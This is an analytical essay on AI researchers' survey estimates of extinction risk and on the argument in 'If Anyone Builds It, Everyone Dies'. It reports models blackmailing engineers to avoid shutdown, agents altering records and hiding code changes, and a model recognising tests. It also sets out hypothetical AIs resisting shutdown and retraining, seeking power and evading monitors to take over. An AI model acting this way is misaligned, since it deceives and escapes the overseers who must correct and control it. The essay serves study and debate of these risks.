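AI Impacts asked researchers about a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, speeding up progress in AI until technology advances more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But when asked directly about the result, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The typical respondent thus takes runaway progress seriously but expects decades to pass between machines that match people and machines that far surpass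 them. That would give institutions much more time to respond than most opponents of AGI expect.

Respondents also considered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not, and opinion on it was divided. Power-seeking is central to the best-known arguments that AI could cause human extinction, so doubts about it may explain much of the disagreement between the average researcher and the opponents.

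The respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with very capable AI systems, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent called this alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, but 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016.

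AI Impacts asked the same researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still think that most people who worry about it are misinformed.

### Faster or slower

The 2023 survey had no question on whether anyone should build AGI. In the closest question, respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming every project changed speed equally.

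| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In total, 35% of respondents wanted slower progress and 39% wanted faster. Most opponents of building AGI would presumably have chosen "much slower", the option closest to a halt, though someone like Yampolskiy, who wants more work on narrow systems, might have hesitated. The 5% share for "much slower" is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that outright opponents were a small minority in 2023.

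Only 5% wanted much slower progress, though 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the people who answered the question on speed were typical of the whole sample, at least 33% of researchers (38 − 5) saw a risk of 10% or more but did not want AI to slow down a lot, so most of those who saw that much risk were not opponents.

### How wording changes the answer

Besides the question with five outcomes, each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. All three referred to AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares the results.

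| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians look stable except for the 10% in the third row, which is strange because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Perhaps a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. The doubling from 5% to 10% also exaggerates the difference. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share giving 10% or more rises just above half. Here that share moved from 47% to 51%, and with samples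 of this size chance could account for the difference.

A less visible inconsistency is probably more important. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general question about extinction. The first figure should be at least as high, because "extremely bad" ought to cover at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and because that question assumed that HLMI exists. Respondents may have had reasons for the lower figure, such as thinking that disempowerment need not be terrible. It seems likelier that they gave disaster a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, most of which weren't disasters. A researcher's P(doom) may therefore depend on which other outcomes the question lists.

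Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that literal extinction may account for only a small part of these probabilities, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. So the common survey summary "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" goes beyond the results.

The way a question is asked can greatly change the estimates of people outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A similar drop would turn an estimate of 5% into about one in 20 million.

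AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5% stands for a minute probability. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. These are good reasons to doubt that people meant something tiny, but they don't establish that the typical researcher had any probability in mind before being asked for one.

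In an older survey, from 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The survey had a target population of 6,323. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, reported the result less precisely in Fortune, saying that a third of researchers thought AI could lead to such a catastrophe.

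That is close to the survey's wording, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning, so a person who put the chance at 3% could reasonably have agreed or disagreed. A nuclear war also might not kill everyone. The result is useful evidence that worry about catastrophe was already common in one part of the field in 2022, but it doesn't show how likely those researchers thought a catastrophe was.

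### The greatest single worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject AI Impacts' whole approach. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having special access to the future and hides the variety of their opinions. They instead asked respondents to write, in their own words, what one thing about AI worried them most. In this University College London survey, 3% named existential risk.

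The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand, allowing up to three categories for each answer. These were some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
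| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers worried about hype than about extinction. But the 3.4% figure for extinction depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team put one respondent's fear of handing high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing that its aims matched ours under "alignment and control", and another's prediction of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment". Many people would call both of these worries about existential risk. The combined share for the three labels is at most 8.4%, about the same as for misinformation, and would be lower if any answers received more than one of them.

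Even 8.4% is much smaller than the majority who gave AI Impacts a figure of 5% or more. Both results can be true, because AI Impacts' own respondents worried most about misinformation and also gave extinction-level outcomes a median probability of 5%. When asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, both at 73%. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe came seventh.

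In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three domains of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth out of 24 for severity, so experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they consider it. The five-year horizon also affects their choices, since a researcher who expects AGI in 2045 has no reason to list losing control of it.

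O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, which makes the conclusion hard to accept as it stands. They did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest. Even so, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

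The survey is better evidence of researchers' general attitude toward AI, which was mostly positive. Tech Brew reported that 54% thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

### Who declined to answer

Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that asking people to put a probability on extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Another critic in the article questioned who was choosing to respond, and pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from AI ethics conferences, where researchers might have had different priorities.

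AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so very few can have quit because of the questions Dietterich disliked.

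A few people do what Dietterich did and leave after looking at the questions. About 15% of those who looked left without answering anything. Suppose that every one of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The share of researchers giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to

0.85 × 58% ≈ 49%.

That is the worst case, and it still leaves about half of the researchers seeing a risk of one in twenty or more.

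The people who never opened the survey could matter more, because there were so many of them. If researchers who see at least a 5% risk were 1.4 times as likely to take part as the others, their true share would be just under half, and the true median below 5%. If they were twice as likely, their share would be about 41%. Neither ratio is implausible for a survey with a 15% response rate, so the exact median is only a rough estimate.

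There is good reason to think the bias is smaller than this, however. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey in order to warn others about it. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who came from the AI safety community.

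Some of the known biases would instead make the survey understate researchers' concern. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women were also under-represented, but they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That is plausible, since people who expect little from AI, or dread it, have less reason to work on it.

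The London survey has the same problems. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those they invited, and offered no payment. The closest comparable figure for AI Impacts, which counts people who reached the last question, was 14%. AI Impacts therefore has a much stronger case that its respondents resemble the profession. Dietterich still has a point about framing, whatever the response rate. A questionnaire that asks about extinction will produce numbers about extinction, even from people who would never have raised the subject.

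### People who work on existential risk

The 59 respondents to the February 2026 summit survey gave much higher estimates. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or higher.

The lowest answer at the summit equalled the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Part of the gap arises because the summit question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. One respondent thought most of the danger came from later effects, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The question also set a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered the answers.

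Most of the gap surely comes from who attended. The organisers invited people for their work on existential risk, and people rarely take up that work if they think the risk is negligible. The organisers acknowledge this selection effect. Critics added that the guests came largely from one network of organisations with similar views, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted some of the conclusions the survey then reported. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos.

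The spread of opinion is more interesting than the average because the respondents had similar concerns and had read much of the same material. Half of them still gave answers outside the range from 14% to 50%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates explain little of the spread.

The summit was not a survey of people who oppose building AGI either. The organisers did not ask whether anyone should build it, though one respondent wanted far more resources for a slowdown, pause or moratorium. One critic listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaigners for a pause among the groups outside the network that most of the guests came from. If that critic is right, the 59 answers may show more worry than AI researchers in general feel, but less than the people most opposed to building AGI do.

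### Opinion since 2023

AI Impacts collected its 2,778 responses before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and some of the forecasts have proved inaccurate. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. AI systems were proving new theorems by 2026, much earlier than forecast.

The 5% is not necessarily out of date in the same way, because researchers' estimates of the risk did not rise as their timelines shortened. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

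The next round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates seem to have moved earlier again. AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey was larger.

Interviews suggest that researchers close to the frontier were taking fast progress more seriously by 2025. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks. In 17 of the interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement,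 although a larger group, mostly academics, had little concern about it. One sceptic expected the change to be gradual and easy to observe. The sample was small and hand-picked, so these counts are weak evidence about the profession as a whole, but they suggest that surveys have paid too little attention to the division between academics and the people building the largest systems.

Some individual warnings have become much starker since then. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano has worked on this danger for years, so his alarm is better evidence about the state of the technology than about what the average researcher expects.

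The November 2026 majority for slowing or stopping frontier development, which Sandle reported, is the latest sign of a wider change. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. Some of the increase since then is probably real. But the 2023 question asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic and offered no option to stop, and much smaller differences in wording have changed researchers' answers before.

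## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Some opponents of building superintelligence think it would almost certainly kill everyone. The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In *The Problem*, MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5%.

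Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence that developers build with something like today's methods and understanding. They don't argue that machines of merely human ability would kill everyone, although MIRI doubts that AI would stay at that level for long. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training selects for behaviour and does not specify an AI's goals.
2. The goals an AI ends up with differ from the ones its developers intended.
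3. A capable agent with almost any goal gains from survival, resources and freedom from interference.
4. A superhuman AI would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People cannot correct the first serious failure, because it kills them.

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards even when circumstances change. A system can have a goal without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no ill will towards its opponent, but it steers towards checkmate and changes its tactics whenever the opponent gets in the way.

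Rob Bensinger (2023), in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives a shorter version of the argument, which is that AI that can do science will probably far surpass human scientists, that nobody is on track to know how to aim it at a chosen goal, and that AI with unintended goals will tend to seek control of all resources. He also thinks people should start out pessimistic about any new, complex software that has to be safe, because such software usually goes wrong in ways nobody expected. His pessimism depends heavily on AI arriving before anyone understands how to align it, and he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

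### Behaviour and goals

Developers create a modern AI by training a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. In the training procedure, called gradient descent, a program scores the network's output, calculates how a tiny change to each number would have affected the score, and shifts all the numbers slightly to improve it. Repeating this many times strengthens whatever internal mechanisms produce high-scoring behaviour, including mechanisms that no developer would have chosen.

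In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect bad results. Squirrels hide nuts, which helps them survive the winter and breed. They do it from an urge rather than as part of a plan to breed, because the urge was enough and their ancestors had to eat long before any squirrel could have made such a plan. Humans acquired a taste for sugar in much the same way, and it was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

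Yudkowsky and Soares see something similar in chatbots. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that people like, one that tries to help will score almost the same as one that tries to win approval. Some chatbots have flattered users to the point of feeding a psychosis, which suggests to Yudkowsky and Soares that training has produced an urge to please.

MIRI distinguishes two problems, which researchers call outer and inner alignment. Developers might choose the wrong goal (outer), as in stories about people who get exactly what they wished for, or they might be unable to train any chosen goal into the system (inner). MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, since choosing a good goal doesn't help if training can't instil it.

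Critics have often attacked the comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding instead. Breeders watch their animals, decide which traits to encourage and can change course in the next generation. Dogs are a fairly encouraging precedent, but they are much less intelligent than their breeders, so they aren't evidence of what happens when the thing being bred is more intelligent.

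Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training and evolution differ, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that some of the differences increase the danger. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce a whole brain. It has no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so genes that made people sincerely friendly were a compact way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so sincerity is less useful as a shortcut.

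That is a good reason not to expect AI to become kind in the way humans did. It also weakens evolution as evidence that AI's goals will go wrong. If natural selection differs this much from training, the fact that it produced people who use contraceptives is little help in predicting how often training will miss its target, or by how much.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, draws on his experience to object to this argument in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He agrees that AI systems sometimes scheme, hack and lie, but says developers can often trace this to something specific in training, such as rewards for passing coding tests. Both sides therefore accept that training produces unintended drives, but they disagree about whether developers will find and fix them in time.

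### How far alignment training carries over

Some experiments from 2026 tested whether training can change more than a model's behaviour in familiar situations. Anthropic had earlier placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Anthropic's own model, Claude, from doing this.

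Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than showing the behaviour alone. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation cut it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice to people with ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

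The result with advice is the most relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In the training data the AI advised a human who faced a dilemma, but in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about a well-behaved AI cut misbehaviour more than threefold, even though this material was unrelated to the test scenario. MIRI compares current methods to training a tiger not to eat you, which teaches the tiger to associate certain acts with certain consequences without changing its desires. If training did only that, advice and stories should have had little effect.

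Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how a model should behave, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as evidence that good examples don't determine an AI's goals. Their opponents could reply that developers can use the earlier documents to determine those goals.

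In a follow-up to the blackmail research, Anthropic reported that developers had made substantial progress on the original tests, but that agents in new simulated workplaces had altered records, hidden a code change and mislabelled a transcript. According to figures Clauday reports, training on good responses without the deliberation left most of the blackmail in place.

Alignment training thus only sometimes carries over to very different situations, which supports the claim that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a difference so large that the AI would place almost no value on human survival. A model that gives thoughtful ethical advice and also falsifies a record has unreliable goals, but not necessarily alien ones.

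Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is impressed by current models but still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and that he would find it hard to choose between what a wiser, better-informed Claude 3 Opus would want and what a median human would want. But as the title indicates, he doesn't think this solves the problem for later systems.

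### Instrumental convergence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an AI does end up with an odd goal, it hardly matters which one. As they put it in *Instrumental Convergence*, drivers have many different destinations, but almost all need to stop for fuel.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out two theses behind this argument in a paper for the journal *Minds and Machines*. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine needn't be kind. The second is instrumental convergence, which he claims only for sufficiently intelligent agents.

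An AI whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would prove no more theorems once it was off. It also has a reason to resist retraining, because it would prove fewer theorems if it were given a new goal. More computers would let it prove more theorems. People might switch it off, retrain it or build a rival superintelligence that competes for the same computers, so it has a reason to remove their ability to interfere. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

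MIRI describes three ways superhuman AI could lead to extinction. An AI could take the matter and energy that people need to live, it could kill people as potential rivals, or its rapidly multiplying machinery could heat and pollute the planet until nobody could survive. None of these requires malice, and MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a construction site.

Bensinger considers choosing at random among all plans that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as building a fast-running emulation of a human brain. He argues that most of these plans would kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. He admits that random choice is a poor model of machine learning, but thinks current methods will produce plans that are more like random ones than like those of brilliant, well-meaning humans. Training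 on human writing doesn't reassure him, because he thinks a system can predict people without resembling them.

An AI could take power without killing everyone. Some optimists appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people didn't keep trading with horses after they had cars. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on trade alone, but an AI that cared about people even slightly might still spare them. Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of a takeover seriously, expects about half of people to survive one.

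### Whether trained AI would have such goals

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review by three philosophers, points out that the argument that AI would seek power works only under certain assumptions. It must assume, for example, that the AI cares about outcomes in an open-ended way. An AI that stops once it has booked a flight has no reason to seek more power.

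MIRI replies that to finish a difficult project that lasts for years, a system has to anticipate obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. MIRI regards this as essentially the same as having a goal, and expects companies to build such systems because they are useful.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* suggests that "coherence arguments" may give reason to expect AI systems to become more goal-directed over time. The usual illustration is a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Starting with tea, this person would pay 10p to swap it for cocoa, another 10p to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third 10p to get back to tea. They would then have the drink they started with and 30p less. An agent that noticed this pattern would have a reason to make its preferences consistent.

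But consistent preferences needn't be ambitious. An agent that always prefers to finish its assigned job and then stop can't lose money in this way either. AI Impacts acknowledges that some goals would produce very constrained behaviour, but doubts that AI with those goals would be valuable. That doubt is partly a prediction about what customers will pay for, and plenty would pay for a system that does a long job well and then stops.

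Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four consecutive operations in each, so it goes through roughly 500 steps before producing a token. They expected later systems to think more deeply, and by August 2025 they found the newest models harder to call shallow.

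In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that the best models can now work coherently for long periods. MIRI was right to expect companies to build more persistent AI. There is much less evidence that persistence on assigned tasks leads an AI to develop open-ended goals of its own, and in 2023 the median researcher thought leading AI systems would probably not seek power.

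### Winning a conflict

MIRI pictures superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. In one week, each would do nearly 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects the resulting conflict with humanity to resemble a modern army fighting an 11th-century one.

Two centuries' worth of thinking wouldn't necessarily produce two centuries of technological progress, because experiments take time. MIRI accepts this, but expects a superintelligence to plan the way designers of space probes do, with simulations and very few real tests. It might also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which it could test quickly. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic post in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give these delays more weight, observing that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of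 use. Such delays matter more in medicine than in war, since an attacker wouldn't need to know a weapon's long-term side effects.

MIRI also uses Stuart Russell's comparison with chess, in which the whole world is the board. But chess players normally start with equal forces, and a grandmaster with a large enough head start can beat the best program. Humanity would start with all the armies, factories and power stations. How much this helps depends on how quickly AI becomes superhuman and how much of that head start people have handed over to AI by then.

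### How fast AI could become superhuman

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards, and some people expect AI to make a similar leap. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Animals collectively do billions of steps of learning during their lives, and nearly all of it is lost when they die. A species that can pass on what it learns will therefore advance suddenly. AI training already stores learning in the network, so AI has no similar gain left to make.

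The case for a sudden jump now depends mainly on recursive self-improvement. Conitzer, writing in November 2026, tried a simple version of it as an ordinary user. He gave an AI a single general instruction to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The new model was not very good, which is unsurprising given how little computing power was available. Conitzer points out that AI systems inside the companies have far more, and suggests that a few algorithmic advances might be enough for an AI to train something larger and more capable than itself.

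Conitzer doesn't claim that this proves a runaway process is coming, but he sees at least three possible results if one does take off. AI could become a much stronger version of what exists today, mostly confined to computers. It could act in the physical world through factories and robots, for reasons people can still understand. Or it could think in ways people cannot follow at all, and asking for human feedback would then be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He doesn't know how anyone would argue that one of these is more likely than another. That uncertainty is a reason not to call the process safe, but it also makes 90% confidence in extinction hard to justify.

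Barak doubts that self-improvement would be instantaneous. If one generation of AI takes eight months to train and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, then an endless series of generations takes

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 months.

Even this assumes that training times keep halving. Barak expects the need for new chips and data centres to slow progress down.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates when the process would feed itself. His central quantity is

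R = χa / σ.

Here *a* measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If *a* is 3, χ is one half and σ is 1, then R is 1.5. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

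In Burtsev's basic model, more money and computing power speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't by itself show that a runaway process has begun. Such a process could also begin before anybody noticed an acceleration, and it could die out as research became harder. Nobody yet knows the real value of R, because existing tests of AI don't measure how much a gain in research ability speeds up the work that follows.

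Burtsev also finds that, however much research AI systems do, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher. With R at 1.5 and τ at six months, the effect would take at least ten months to double. If τ were one week, it could double in as little as 12 days. A jump from human-level to overwhelming ability within a few weeks would therefore require very short development cycles, a much larger R, or both.

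A slower transition could make a takeover much less likely, because people would have more time to study dangerous systems and could use AI to help defend themselves. One commenter on MIRI's essay guessed that three years with near-human AGI would make a takeover about a third as likely as it would be without that period.

### One chance or many

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a slower transition and still expect disaster. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguish the time before any AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers need methods that work in the second period but can safely test them only in the first. Suppose you tested whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town whose residents could still beat him up. Even if he behaved well, you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

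Nobody can learn from a failure that has killed everyone. The disputed claim is that earlier, smaller failures won't teach people enough. Barak thinks they will. He expects many generations of "Bobs", each with more responsibility than the last. If they had hidden aims, he would expect some to do visible damage long before any could take over the world. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit this. Barak thinks humanity will have many chances to get safety right, though he adds that it is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

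Large numbers of AI systems would make secrecy harder. If 100 copies each had an independent 5% chance of giving themselves away, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

But copies of the same model aren't independent. If one of them finds a way past the monitoring, the others may find it too.

Several people who replied to Barak thought that developers would learn the wrong lesson from early failures. Companies have commercial reasons to train away any misbehaviour they see. The observed rate could then fall to zero because the AI had become better at recognising tests, and everybody would think the problem was solved. Something like this has already happened. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Anthropic's tests found Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be 0% misaligned, but the model had noticed that it was being tested. The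 researchers found this out, which supports Barak, but the score itself was very little evidence that the model was aligned.

Another participant in the discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting doesn't have to break anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of Newtonian mechanics, which passed a huge range of tests but would still give wrong answers for a payload sent to another star at close to the speed of light. Nobody has a good enough theory of how AI systems make decisions to say which example better fits an AI that could really take over. This uncertainty gives Yudkowsky and Soares a strong argument against relying on tests, but a weaker one for near-certain failure, because methods that nobody has fully tested sometimes work.

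Some developers hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem. Conitzer calls relying entirely on this a "Hail Mary" approach. If AI takes over all further alignment research, building the AI researcher is the last alignment work that people do, so they would again have only one chance to get it right, which Barak hopes to avoid.

### Why they treat doom as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares think several things must all go right for humanity to survive superhuman AI. Someone has to work out how to give an AI good goals, get those goals into the system, and make sure they last as it becomes more capable, all before a less careful developer builds superhuman AI. In their view, failure at any of these would be enough for disaster. People often imagine the opposite, that a catastrophe would require a long series of events and preventing any one of them would save everyone.

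MIRI doesn't think uncertainty should pull the estimated chance of human extinction towards 50%. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make the chance of winning 50%. MIRI argues that most goals an AI could have would be fatal to humans, so not knowing which goal it will have should make people more worried.

The lottery comparison is sound if an AI's goal resembles a random draw. But developers use training to influence that draw, and the experiments on Claude suggest it has some effect. Bensinger himself doesn't think the need for many things to go right is decisive. NASA's rockets usually launch successfully, even though many parts have to work at once.

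He also quotes an exchange in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure that his whole way of thinking about the problem was correct. Suppose that Yudkowsky's model implies a 98% chance of doom and that the rival models imply 10%. Someone who gave his model an 80% chance of being right would estimate

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.80.

To reach 90% overall, they would need to be about 91% confident in his model.

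Yudkowsky answered that every hard problem attracts optimists who haven't understood it, and that if their presence alone lowered the estimate, nobody could ever recognise a hopeless situation. He is right that a crowd of optimists isn't evidence of safety. But Englander had said the rival views should be weighted, and some of them come from people who have worked on alignment for years. To dismiss those views, Yudkowsky needs to show where the arguments for them fail.

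Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares provide too little evidence and that their book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies, in an essay quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The complaint is partly fair. Researchers can now test some of the claims about training, but the claims about what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to take over remain almost entirely theoretical.

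### Yampolskiy's route to 99%

Yampolskiy reaches about 99% for a different reason: he thinks controlling a more intelligent agent is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, as Adler points out in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI would delay superintelligence for generations if necessary to get it right.

In his 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order will look for a safe place to stop, and one that tries to work out what the passenger wants might drive to a petrol station with a toilet. A car that decides for itself what is best might take the passenger to the gym. The passenger has less control as the car relies more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy also argues that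 people can't fully predict the decisions of something more intelligent than they are, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent.

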